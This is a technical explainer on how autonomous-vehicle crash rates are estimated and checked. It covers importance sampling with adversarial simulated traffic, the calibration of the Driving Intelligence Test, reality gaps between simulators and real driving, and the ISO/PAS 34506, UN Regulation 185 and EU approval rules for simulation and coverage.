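For longer drives, the program needs to learn when a dangerous manoeuvre is worth making. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to do this. It takes the positions and speeds of surrounding traffic and sets the probability that the most critical vehicle makes an adversarial manoeuvre. When that vehicle isn't making one, it behaves naturally, as the other vehicles do throughout.

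Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this task because of the "curse of rarity" that Liu and Feng described. The team therefore removed the uncritical states, in which no manoeuvre would noticeably change the chance of a crash, and connected the remaining ones. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and made the tested vehicle brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lane into the opening and caused a collision. Removing the 28 uncritical steps in between lets the training link the crash directly to the first cut-in.

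To test the idea, the team trained two networks to cause as many crashes as possible, one on all the data and one only on critical states. Training only on critical states discarded 80.5% of the runs completely and 99.3% of all steps. That network learned to cause crashes, while the one trained on all the data made no progress. By Liu and Feng's variance argument, keeping 0.7% of the steps should cut the variance of the training corrections to at most about 0.7% of its value with all the data, at least early in training.

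A tester who wants a crash rate needs more than crashes. The estimate also has to be precise, and its variance for a single test is

σ² = E[I × W²] − P(A)²

where I is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it does not, W is the weight, and E is the average over runs drawn from q. Since P(A) is fixed, the network can only reduce the first term. It receives a reward of 0 for a run without a crash. A crash gives

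−W(network) × W(data)

where the first weight uses the probabilities the network would assign and the second uses those of the policy that collected the training data. Suppose a crash has a natural probability of one in a million, and the data policy produces it once in 1,000 runs, for a weight of 0.001. If the network would produce it once in 10,000 runs, its own weight is 0.01 and the reward is −0.00001. If it would produce it once in 100 runs, the reward is −0.0000001. The network therefore improves its score by making the crash more common.

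A network that collects its own data can also improve its score by no longer causing that kind of crash, since runs without a crash score 0. This seems to have happened when Feng and colleagues tried such on-policy training. The crash rate rose during training, which looked like success, but the finished test underestimated the vehicle's true crash rate in the simulation. Off-policy training avoids this problem by collecting all the data with a fixed policy, in which the critical vehicle makes the adversarial manoeuvre 1% of the time. Every kind of crash this policy can cause therefore keeps appearing in the data, whatever the network does.

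The table below shows how many tests the team needed to bring the half-width of the confidence interval down to 30% of the estimate.

| Setting | Plain tests | Accelerated tests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
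| Motorway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

Estimating the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence takes about 30 crashes. The simulated vehicle crashed once in 6.3 million plain tests, which gives the figure of 190 million tests. In the accelerated traffic it crashed in 0.32% of tests, so 91,000 tests would include about 290 crashes. Reaching the same precision took ten times as many crashes because their weights were uneven. The 91,000 tests don't include training the traffic, which ran on 500 processor cores. But the team reused the trained traffic on a second vehicle model without retraining and still needed about 1,000 times fewer tests than with plain sampling.

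The weighted crash rates for different types of crash also matched those from plain simulation. However, at one crash in 6.3 million tests, the team's 234 million plain tests would have included only about 37 crashes across all types, which limits the strength of this evidence.

On the test tracks, a real Lincoln MKZ running an older version of Autoware drove among virtual cars. The software received the virtual cars' positions by radio, so the tests did not cover its ability to detect traffic. Even accelerated testing would normally have taken around 10,000 laps, so the team simplified the traffic models for the track tests. These tests reached the target precision in 156 laps, which means that the car crashed into virtual traffic in at least about one lap in six. The results show that the method can work with a real vehicle, but the crash rates apply only to the simplified traffic.

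### "Unbiased" relative to the traffic model

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they have the same expected value as estimates from plain tests in the same simulated traffic. The estimates could still be wrong for real roads. The team argues that the simulated traffic can stand in for real traffic because they built it from naturalistic driving data, but importance sampling cannot test this argument.

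In their motorway traffic model, other cars choose among 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s² or change lane, which takes exactly one second. No car brakes harder than 4 m/s², although about 1% of the human drivers in the cut-in data for the Behavioral Competency Test braked harder than 4.41 m/s². If the tested vehicle would hit a car that braked at 7 m/s², neither plain nor accelerated tests would reveal it, because such braking has a P(x) of zero and no choice of q changes that.

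### The Driving Intelligence Test

Models built from normal driving usually produce too few crashes, or none. The Driving Intelligence Test, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026 alongside the Behavioral Competency Test, adds human error to the traffic and adjusts that error until the simulated crash rate matches crash statistics. The test runs on a simulated copy of Mcity, a test site in Michigan with six signalised junctions and three roundabouts, and covers city driving at up to 30 mph, by day, in sunny or cloudy weather.

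At each step, every simulated driver has a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a certain time. A driver who ignores a car in the next lane may cut in on it, and one who ignores a crossing car may fail to give way. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the underlying simulator, describes each such event by its trigger, resulting behaviour and probability. For example, a rear-end conflict may begin only if the car ahead is within 20 m and at least 5 m/s slower.

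Liu and colleagues base this on a survey of crash causes, which attributes 41% of crashes to recognition errors such as inattention, 33% to poor decisions, 11% to poor vehicle control and 7% to sleep and similar factors. But their model simulates all of these causes as a driver ignoring other road users. A driver who sees the other car but misjudges its speed appears in the simulation only if inattention happens to cause the same movement.

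To calibrate the model, the team first uses published studies of crash causes to set how much each kind of error contributes to each type of crash. It then multiplies the probability of error i by a factor Iᵢ, on the assumption that crashes rise in proportion:

simulated rate of crash type k = Σ Aₖᵢ × Iᵢ

where Aₖᵢ is the contribution of error i to crash type k. An optimiser picks the factors that bring the simulated rates as close as possible to the real ones. Each factor must stay between 0.5 and 2, because the assumption holds only for modest changes, so the team reruns the simulation and repeats the process.

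Suppose that ignoring the car ahead causes 1.2 rear-end crashes and 0.3 angle crashes per million miles, and that ignoring a crossing car causes another 0.5 angle crashes. The real rates are 1.8 for rear-end crashes and 1.05 for angle crashes. Matching the rear-end rate requires multiplying the first error's rate by 1.8 / 1.2 = 1.5, which also raises its angle crashes to 0.45. That leaves 0.6 angle crashes for the second error, so its factor is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2.

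After calibration, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the simulation is realistic.

### Does the match with human drivers validate the simulation?

Most of this agreement follows from the calibration. In a May 2025 preprint with the same crash figures, Liu and colleagues state that they used the Michigan crash data to set the error probabilities, and that this ensures that the crash rate, types and locations match the records. They then compared the simulation with those same records, so the match shows that the optimiser worked but is not independent evidence that the simulated traffic is realistic. Agreement to within 2.3% may also be partly luck, since a standard error that small requires about 1,900 crashes, or some 650 million miles of plain simulation.

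A simulation can have the right crash rate for human drivers and still give the wrong one for an ADS. Suppose one simulation produces 300 conflicts per million miles, of which human drivers fail to avoid 1%, and another produces 30, of which they fail to avoid 10%. Both give three crashes per million miles. An ADS that fails to avoid 0.5% of conflicts would crash 1.5 times per million miles in the first simulation and 0.15 times in the second. Measuring how often conflicts occur in real traffic could show which simulation is more realistic, but crash statistics cannot.

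The target rate of 3.00 also has problems. It is for all of Michigan, while the simulated vehicle drives only on city streets in good daylight. It also covers only reported crashes, so if half of all crashes go unreported, the calibration makes simulated drivers too careful. The simulation of ordinary traffic has even less support. The team had no real measurements to compare with its traffic density, speeds and waiting times at signals, and the 2025 preprint describes using the simulator's default settings for lane changes.

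A better check would compare the simulation with data not used to calibrate it. The team could calibrate on some years or cities and predict the others, or compare the simulated near-miss rate per mile with the rate in recordings from the same kind of streets.

### Three crashes per thousand miles

Liu and colleagues ran Autoware.Universe, the newer version of Autoware that failed eight of the 14 competencies, for about 3,500 laps of the simulated site, which took 936 hours of computing. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. As in the competency test, the software received the exact positions of other road users, so the estimate excludes any crashes caused by poor sensing.

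The laps also exposed faults the team had not designed a test for. When another car slightly encroached on its path in a small roundabout, the vehicle replanned its route and then stayed where it was. This fault occurred only when the two cars were in particular relative positions, and the developers fixed it after the team reported it. In another case, the vehicle stopped in the middle of a junction to give way to a car facing a red light, because its predictions did not account for traffic lights.

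The conclusion that this software is far less safe than a human driver would probably hold even if the traffic model were wrong by a factor of ten or even 100. A vehicle close to human performance would be much harder to judge, and even the choice of benchmark would matter. The 2023 paper by Feng and colleagues uses 1.9 crashes per million miles for American drivers, about a third less than the Michigan figure. A crash rate per mile also usually counts a two-car crash once, although it involves two drivers, while a test of one vehicle counts every crash that vehicle has.

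The test also does little to show that the acceleration works when crashes are rare. At three crashes per thousand miles, about 10,000 miles of plain simulation would include 30 crashes and match the 30% precision of the 2023 experiments. For a vehicle as safe as the average driver, plain simulation would take 10 million miles to reach that precision. The paper's text gives no confidence interval for the 3.01.

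According to the 2025 preprint, the team also excluded some laps, including laps in which the vehicle got stuck. A car that stops in a roundabout is a hazard to traffic behind it, so a reviewer should ask how many laps the team removed and what happened in them.

On the real test site, the team drove a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware.Universe among virtual cars, again without testing perception. They observed various crashes over several laps but reported no crash rate. In one crash, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it.

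### A missing term in the sampling formula

The October paper describes its sampling distribution as a weighted average of natural behaviour and criticality, and cites the 2021 paper for the method. But the formula it prints is

q(u) = ε × V(u)/C, with ε = 3,000

This formula lacks the natural term εP(u) from the 2021 formula and has ε where the original has 1 − ε. Since the values of V(u)/C add up to 1, the printed probabilities add up to 3,000. For the three manoeuvres in the earlier table, they would be 0, 674 and 2,326. The 0 is a problem even without the factor of 3,000, because the car would never stay in its lane at a critical moment and the test would miss any crash that happens when it does. The paper also attributes the ε value of 3,000 to the 2021 paper, which tested values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

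The formula probably describes the software poorly. The 2025 preprint gives the same formula but explains that the program multiplies the base probability of each predicted collision by 3,000, up to a limit of 0.1 at junctions and 0.01 elsewhere. A collision with a base probability of one in a million would get a probability of 0.003 and a weight of 1/3,000. If the driver behaves naturally the rest of the time, the probabilities sum to 1 and the estimate can be unbiased. The October paper omits this explanation. The team published its code with the preprint, so a reviewer can check which rule the program follows.

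If every crash had a weight of 1/3,000, the vehicle would have to crash nine times per mile to produce the estimate of 3.01 weighted crashes per thousand miles, which is implausible because each lap ended at the first crash. Most of the estimate must therefore come from crashes with much larger weights, either because the limit restricted the multiplication or because the vehicle crashed in traffic that the program had hardly changed.

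### Warning signs in a weighted estimate

**A few dominant weights** can make the estimate unreliable even when the test is large. In the first example, ten crashes each had a weight of 0.0001. If one of them had a weight of 0.01 instead, the estimate would be 10.9 in 10 million, and that crash would account for 92% of it. Without that crash, the estimate would be 0.9 in 10 million. A reviewer should check what share of the total comes from the largest weight and closely examine the crash that produced it.

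**Effective sample size** expresses the same problem as a single number:

n_eff = (Σ W)² / Σ W²

The effective sample size is 10 for ten crashes with equal weights. With the one large weight it is 1.2, so the ten crashes give little more information than a single crash. The relative standard error is roughly 1/√n_eff, which is about 90% in this case. The sums should include only the crashes. Including all 10,000 tests in the original example gives an effective sample size of about 9,000, which is misleading because the estimate still depends on ten crashes.

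The average weight over all tests, including those without a crash, should be close to 1. In the example, 9,000 ordinary trials have a weight of 1.11 and 1,000 dangerous ones have a weight of 0.0001, so the average is 1.00. An average far from 1 suggests that q misses part of the traffic or that the program calculates q incorrectly. This check would quickly catch a program whose probabilities added up to 3,000.

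**Crash types that never appear** are harder to notice. Suppose that ordinary trials, which the example assumed to be safe, also end in a crash once in 10 million. The true rate is then 2 in 10 million. The 9,000 ordinary trials have less than a 0.1% chance of including such a crash, so the tester almost always reports 1 in 10 million. If one does occur, its weight of 1.11 raises the estimate to more than 1,000 in 10 million. The method is still unbiased, because the estimates average out to the true rate over many repetitions, but a tester normally runs the test only once.

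By the 3/n rule, the 9,000 crash-free trials alone show with 95% confidence only that the crash rate in ordinary trials is below 1 in 3,000. A reviewer can compare the crash types in the test with those in police records and ask about any that are absent. Near misses are also useful because they are common enough to appear in plain simulation. In 2023, Feng and colleagues found that the weighted distributions of time to collision and distance in near misses agreed with those from plain tests.

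**A surrogate unlike the tested vehicle** makes both problems more likely. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which a small language model, trained to produce one chosen word more often, was used to estimate the probabilities of five events. The error was smallest when the event was the appearance of that word, and larger when the event could also happen without the word or required other words as well. A surrogate that crashes only in close cut-ins would likewise be a poor guide for testing a vehicle that also hits stopped cars.

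The Driving Intelligence Test uses human driving behaviour as its surrogate, but Autoware.Universe drives very differently from a human. In the Behavioral Competency Test, it hit pedestrians in situations that required only gentle braking. A human-like surrogate would avoid most such crashes, so the program would do little to make these situations more common. They would then occur about as rarely as in ordinary traffic, and any crash in them would have a weight close to 1. A surrogate based on the vehicle's previous software release would probably match the vehicle more closely, although it could miss faults that the update introduced.

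Repeating the estimate with a second, quite different q is a good test for all these problems. If the two results differ by more than their standard errors, at least one estimate is missing important crashes.

None of these checks can detect an error in P(x). If the true exposure in the cut-in example is three times the assumed one, the ten weights are still equal, the effective sample size is still 10 and the average weight is still 1. But changing P(x) changes only the weights, so a team that has stored the probabilities for each run can test how much such an error would matter without running new simulations. If the exposure of dangerous cut-ins could plausibly lie between 0.5 and 3 in 100,000, the estimated crash rate lies between 0.5 and 3 in 10 million, before adding the uncertainty from having only ten crashes.

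## Checking that the simulator can be trusted

The estimates in the previous section assume that a crash in the simulator would also happen on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. A simulator that is easier than real driving misses real failures and gives false confidence, while one that is harder raises false alarms, and engineers waste time on faults the vehicle does not have. Only 61 of the 235 studies reviewed in the paper reported more than one kind of measure, such as both sensor accuracy and safety outcomes, so most of this research cannot show whether a more accurate sensor model leads to more accurate test results.

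### Four parts that can be wrong

In the earlier cut-in with a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the tested vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² after one second and has 1.7 m to spare. The table shows how much a modest error in each part of the simulator would reduce that margin.

| Part | How engineers compare it with reality | Example of an error | Gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle dynamics | Send the same steering, throttle and brake commands to both vehicles | The real brakes are 10% weaker | 0.9 m |
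| Sensors | Run the same perception software on real and simulated data from one scene | The real sensors detect the car 0.2 s later | 2.0 m |
| Other road users | Compare simulated reactions with recorded ones | The other driver slows by 1 m/s in the first second | 2.3 m |
| Timing | Compare the delay between sensor reading and braking | The real brakes respond 0.1 s later | 1.0 m |

Either the sensor error or the other driver's reaction alone would turn the pass into a crash, while the weak brakes and the late response would do so only together. Errors can also cancel each other out. A simulator with overly strong brakes and a delay 0.09 s too long would match the real vehicle at a closing speed of 10 m/s, but would underestimate the distance needed by 1.9 m at 20 m/s.

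**Vehicle dynamics.** In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco replayed recorded commands on a small model car and its simulated copy. The simulated car's turning radius was 45% too small to the left but only 14% too small to the right, possibly because the simulation had been tuned on right turns. A simulator can also match a vehicle's path but get its acceleration and roll wrong. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), the simulated and real vehicles performed the same rotation, but the simulator gave 3.5 to 11 times the real peak lateral acceleration and about a tenth of the real peak roll. Such errors matter most in an emergency swerve, when the tyres are close to losing grip.

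**Sensors.** *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built a simulator from recorded drives and compared its lidar distances with real ones. The median error was about 8 cm, but the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, was 2.85 m. If one distance in 100 were wrong by 28 m, that alone would produce about the same figure. Perception software might ignore such stray points, or it might mistake them for an obstacle and cause the car to brake.

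**Other road users.** A replayed car follows its recorded path even if the tested vehicle has stopped in front of it. Li and colleagues found that using replayed traffic inflated the collision rate but undercounted the collisions that the tested vehicle caused. They gave simulated pedestrians a formula, fitted to recorded crossings, for when to step into the road. Too few cars in the recordings gave way to estimate how strongly this affects pedestrians, so the team chose the strength of that effect themselves. The pedestrians' average position error was 0.27 m, compared with 0.29 m for pedestrians following a scripted path, so this average is a poor measure of whether they react realistically.

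Driving software may run on a faster computer in the laboratory than in the vehicle, which shortens its calculation delay. Some simulators also pause while the software calculates, which hides the delay completely. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, every 0.1 s of hidden delay makes the gap look 1 m larger than it would be on the road.

### The same test, a different verdict

Studies have found that a test's verdict can change between simulators and between repeated runs. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) ran the same driver-assistance tests in two industrial simulators and found notable differences in the safety violations and in how cars and pedestrians moved. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1–5% of its tests that were "flaky", meaning that their verdicts changed when the tests were repeated. *Evaluating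 the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reported that flaky tests were common across two simulators and five test setups.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) tested three lane-keeping systems in three simulators. Only 47% of the failures found by searching in one simulator also occurred in the others. The share rose to 70% when the search ran each test in two simulators and favoured tests that gave consistent results. A failure that occurs in all three simulators is more credible, but it may still result from a flaw they share, such as omitting the same delay.

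Overall agreement between simulators can be misleading. In the SimFusion experiments by Sorokin and colleagues, the fast and detailed simulators produced the same result in 78.5% of cases for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, mostly because the test passed in both. Of the cases that failed in at least one simulator, only about 7% and 4% failed in both. The published figures imply that two simulators with the same failure rates but unrelated results would have agreed in about 77% and 67% of cases, so the fast simulator matched the detailed one little or no better than chance. It is unclear whether the fast simulator's errors were mostly missed failures or false alarms. Sorokin and colleagues say it mainly missed failures, but their precision and recall figures imply that false alarms were more common.

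Repeating a test in the same simulator can also give a different result. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator. The results differed between runs in 96 of them (43.6%). In one cut-in scenario, the other car sometimes pulled ahead and caused a severe crash, and sometimes stayed behind and caused a milder one. In 217 scenarios, the runs had already diverged by the third observation, which suggests that the problem lies in how CARLA sets up the scenario.

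Osikowicz and colleagues' 43.6% counts any change in the number of violations, including violations for driving too slowly, so it is not the share of passes that became failures. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results that varied most, though a known fault in CARLA's collision detection may explain part of this. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave varying results, but the driving software and the scenarios also differed.

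This variation is a particular problem when checking a software update, because a test case that ended in a crash before the update may pass on a single rerun even if the update changed nothing.

### Simulated failures on the track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes one of the few direct comparisons between simulation and a full-size car. In the scenario, a Lincoln running Apollo 3.5 turned right at a junction while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. The team simulated 1,294 versions of this scenario and counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. They then ran seven of the cases on a test track with a pedestrian dummy, with 23 runs in total.

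Two of the seven cases had failed in simulation. On the track, five of their eight runs were unsafe, including one collision. The other five cases had passed in simulation, and 14 of their 15 track runs were safe. In the exception, the smallest distance was 5.85 m in simulation but 1.94 m on the track.

On the track, the car stayed on average 1.5 m further from the pedestrian than in simulation, so the simulator appears conservative. But in six of the 23 runs, the car came closer than predicted, by up to 3.9 m. Some of the difference came from the track test, because a person started the pedestrian dummy by hand after a countdown. In one case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five runs.

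The model-car study tested more combinations of software and course. Lambertenghi and colleagues used an end-to-end system, in which one neural network turns camera images into driving commands, and a modular system, which detects obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives while a computer adds virtual obstacles to its sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended with the car colliding or leaving its lane.

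| System and course | Real car | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Three other combinations | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| All | 7 of 29 | 5 of 29 | 7 of 29 |

The simulated car never failed in a combination in which the real car did, although the overall failure rates look fairly similar, at 24% for the real car and 17% in simulation.

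To find the cause, the team gave the modular system the exact positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs on the difficult course, as it had in simulation. Its failures had therefore come from sensing, which the simulation made too easy. The Mcity tests, which also bypassed sensing, would miss such failures. The experiment used a slow model car indoors with stationary obstacles, so the failure rates do not apply to road vehicles.

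### Simulators that generate camera and lidar data

Testing perception in simulation requires realistic sensor data, and learned simulators now produce it in two main ways. One is to reconstruct a recorded drive in three dimensions and render it from new positions. AETHER represents the scene as many small, soft-edged blobs and calculates camera images and lidar readings from them. This works well near the recorded path but less well away from it, because the original cameras did not record the scene from there.

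Li and colleagues tested rendered images on UniAD, a published driving model. Its detection score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.380 on real images, 0.265 on images rendered from the recorded path, and 0.242 on images rendered 3 m to the side. AETHER marks a moment as trusted if the tested vehicle is close enough to the recorded path and points in nearly the same direction. It sets the distance limit by comparing detection with that on images rendered from the path, rather than on real images. The score at 3 m is 91% of the score on rendered images from the path, but only 64% of the score on real images. A crash marked as trusted could therefore still result from poor images.

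The other way is to use a world model, which generates what the sensors would record next. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes one that runs in a loop with a driving model. The driving model chooses an action, a program called AlpaSim updates the positions of the road users, and OmniDreams generates the next camera images, to which the driving model responds. The paper's example uses NVIDIA's own Alpamayo 1 as the driving model.

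World models can simulate events and conditions that a fleet rarely records. Waymo (2026) describes a simulation that starts with a real event and continues with generated camera and lidar data as the vehicle avoids a car driving the wrong way. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), engineers can also change the weather or time of day with a text prompt.

The companies have published little evidence that the verdicts are accurate. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that in early studies of GAIA-3, a world model from the British company Wayve, simulated tests closely mirrored real driving, and that GAIA-3 cut the rejection rate for synthetic tests to a fifth. The lower rejection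 rate is useful for engineers, but a test can look good enough to keep and still give the wrong verdict.

Simulation can also hide failures when the driving model and the world model learn from similar data. Suppose a fleet has recorded few motorcycles at night. The driving model might miss 5% of them on real roads but only 0.5% in simulation, because the world model renders them like the clearer examples it has seen. The simulation would then understate the miss rate tenfold. Waymo also uses a learned "Critic" to evaluate the driving, and the Critic could have the same weakness.

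Waymo's world model may reduce this problem because it does not depend only on what Waymo's cars have recorded. It builds on Genie 3, which Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied set of videos. But more varied data do not guarantee correct responses to new conditions. The University of York gives the example of a model that learns that poor visibility and collisions tend to occur together. A safety engineer needs to know what worse visibility causes, which this correlation alone does not show.

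The most convincing check uses real data that neither the world model nor the driving model has learned from. Engineers can stage a night-time encounter with a motorcycle on a track, recreate it in the world model and compare how early the driving model detects the motorcycle in the two versions. They can also run an old software release in the simulator and see whether it reproduces the release's known failures on the road.

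### What ISO/PAS 34506 establishes

ISO/PAS 34506, published on 7 October 2026, is the first international scheme for deciding whether a simulator is good enough for this work. It sets out how to qualify a "virtual test environment". According to ISO (2026), it covers both closed-loop tests and open-loop ones, in which the software's decisions do not affect its later inputs.

*First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, from Highways News, lists three levels of qualification: the simulator's performance, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. All three matter because even an accurate simulator gives unreliable results if an update introduces an error or a tester uses it for conditions that nobody checked. The scheme grew out of research funded by Transport Canada. In *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms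 for automated vehicle certification*, Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues based their approach on the operational design domain (ODD) and the purpose of the test, and checked it with track tests.

Qualification under the scheme means an assessor has found the whole environment suitable for a stated use. It does not validate individual models, such as those for tyres or lidar, or evaluate the ADS. A simulator qualified for motorway cut-ins in dry weather would not automatically be qualified for pedestrians in rain. The qualification can support an application under UN Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

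Regulators are still working out how to deal with simulator error. UNECE's *ADS* (June 2026) proposed that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), a report on a workshop about using virtual tests in vehicle rules more widely, lists uncertainties and safety margins among the points that still need agreement.

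### Carrying simulator error into a pass/fail margin

In the meantime, a tester can derive a margin from paired runs:

1. Choose a measure, such as the smallest gap, and run the same cases in simulation and on a track, concentrating on cases near the pass/fail boundary.
2. For each pair, calculate the shortfall, which is the simulated gap minus the real one.
3. Take the largest shortfall as the margin.
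4. Run each new case several times in simulation, and pass it only if the smallest gap in the worst run exceeds the required gap by more than the margin.
5. Treat cases that meet the requirement by less than the margin as undecided, and test them on the track or in a better simulator.

If the pairs are independent and representative, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule also applies here, so 59 pairs give 95% confidence that the margin covers at least 95% of cases.

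Suppose the largest shortfall in 59 cut-ins is 1.2 m and the only requirement is to avoid contact. The cut-in at 20 m and 8 m/s passes with 6.7 m left. The one at 10 m/s passes with 1.7 m left, provided every repeat leaves more than 1.2 m. The cut-in at 18 m that the software update appeared to fix has only 0.2 m left, so it is undecided.

The pedestrian tests from 2020 show how demanding the rule can be. The required distance was 2.5 m, and the real distance fell short of the simulated one by up to 3.9 m, so a case would need a simulated distance of more than 6.4 m to pass. None of the seven cases reached this, not even those the team had chosen as clearly safe. Correcting for the average error instead would lower the simulated threshold to about 1 m, and all seven cases would pass, including the one in which the car hit the dummy.

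The margin also affects the estimated crash rate. In the first importance-sampling example, about 1,000 dangerous cut-ins produced ten crashes and an estimate of 1 in 10 million. If another 15 were undecided, counting them as crashes would raise the estimate to 2.5 in 10 million. Up to 5% of the remaining 975 could be crashes that the simulator missed, which would raise the estimate to 7.4 in 10 million. This limit is pessimistic because most of those cases would clear the margin easily. About 300 pairs would reduce the 5% to 1% and the limit to 3.5 in 10 million, unless the extra pairs revealed a larger shortfall and left more cases undecided.

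## Showing that the tests cover the operating conditions

Even a perfectly accurate simulator shows how a vehicle behaves only in the cases that engineers run. An authority deciding whether to approve the vehicle also needs to know how well those cases represent the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). Coverage measures this, and international rules agreed in June 2026 make it part of approving an automated driving system (ADS).

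### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum that writes rules for vehicles voted for two texts with the same technical requirements, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The UN Regulation falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries accept one another's vehicle approvals. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China, which are not parties to the 1958 agreement.

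Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, notes that the rules centre on a safety case and do not set a single performance figure. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The manufacturer therefore has to propose how much testing is enough, and the authority has to judge the proposal.

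Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a guide from a company that sells coverage software, quotes the paragraphs that matter here. The manufacturer has to:

- document how it identifies and generates scenarios, including normal driving, critical situations and system failures
- explain how it selects scenarios for foreseeable conditions, including those in which the ADS must start a fallback response (paragraph 7.3.2.14)
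- state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage" (paragraph 7.3.2.16)

Under paragraph 8.3.2.1.2, the assessor then checks whether the combined coverage from simulation, track and road tests is enough to support the safety case. The paragraph numbers here are from Regulation No. 185. Safety-case paragraphs whose numbers start with 7.3 in that regulation start with 5.3 in the global text.

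Road testing is one of the three sources of results that the assessor considers, so miles driven can count as evidence if the manufacturer shows which conditions they covered. Foretellix therefore goes too far when it writes that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation.

The quoted paragraphs do not specify how much coverage is "reasonable". In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance under which assessors could consider the operating environment, the vehicle's competencies, the types of scenario and compliance with road rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). According to a footnote, none of the four is enough alone. A second proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they chose, but its revised wording no longer mentions statistical methods for setting a sample size. The guidance is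 still a draft. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so the first manufacturers may have to apply under Regulation No. 185 without it.

In early December 2026, the regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the draft on 30 July, and it takes effect six months after that notice unless more than one-fifth of them object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* lists 62 parties, so 13 objections would block it, and quotes an official who expects it to enter into force in January 2027. A party that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation from the date it takes effect, is not bound by it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the rules would take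 effect in about a month, which does not fit the treaty procedure.

The global text has been in the 1998 agreement's registry since the vote, but it has no direct force in any country. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to start incorporating all or part of the text into its national rules or explain in writing why it cannot.

### How the European Union's rules differ

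*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. It contains a minimum list of scenarios, such as turning across traffic, cut-ins and crossing pedestrians. The manufacturer must use those relevant to the ODD and generate others from recorded data and expert analysis.

Some of the listed scenarios come with numerical limits. If the passengers are seated and belted, the ADS must avoid a collision with a car that cuts in whenever the time to collision is above

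v / (2 × 6) + 0.25 s

where v is the closing speed in m/s, 6 m/s² is the assumed maximum braking, and 0.25 s allows for the delay before the brakes reach full force. The time to collision counts from the moment the other car is more than 30 cm into the lane, and the rule applies only if that car was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.08 s, or a gap of 10.8 m. In the earlier cut-in at 18 m, the time to collision was 1.8 s. The tested vehicle took a second to start braking and crashed, so it would fail.

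The EU regulation also addresses coverage, but less firmly than the UN text. The authority must choose test cases that give "sufficient test coverage", but minimum thresholds for coverage metrics are optional. It must also carry out or witness a set of physical tests, which simulation cannot replace. For overall risk, the regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation but lets manufacturers use another measure. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets the suggested target by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death.

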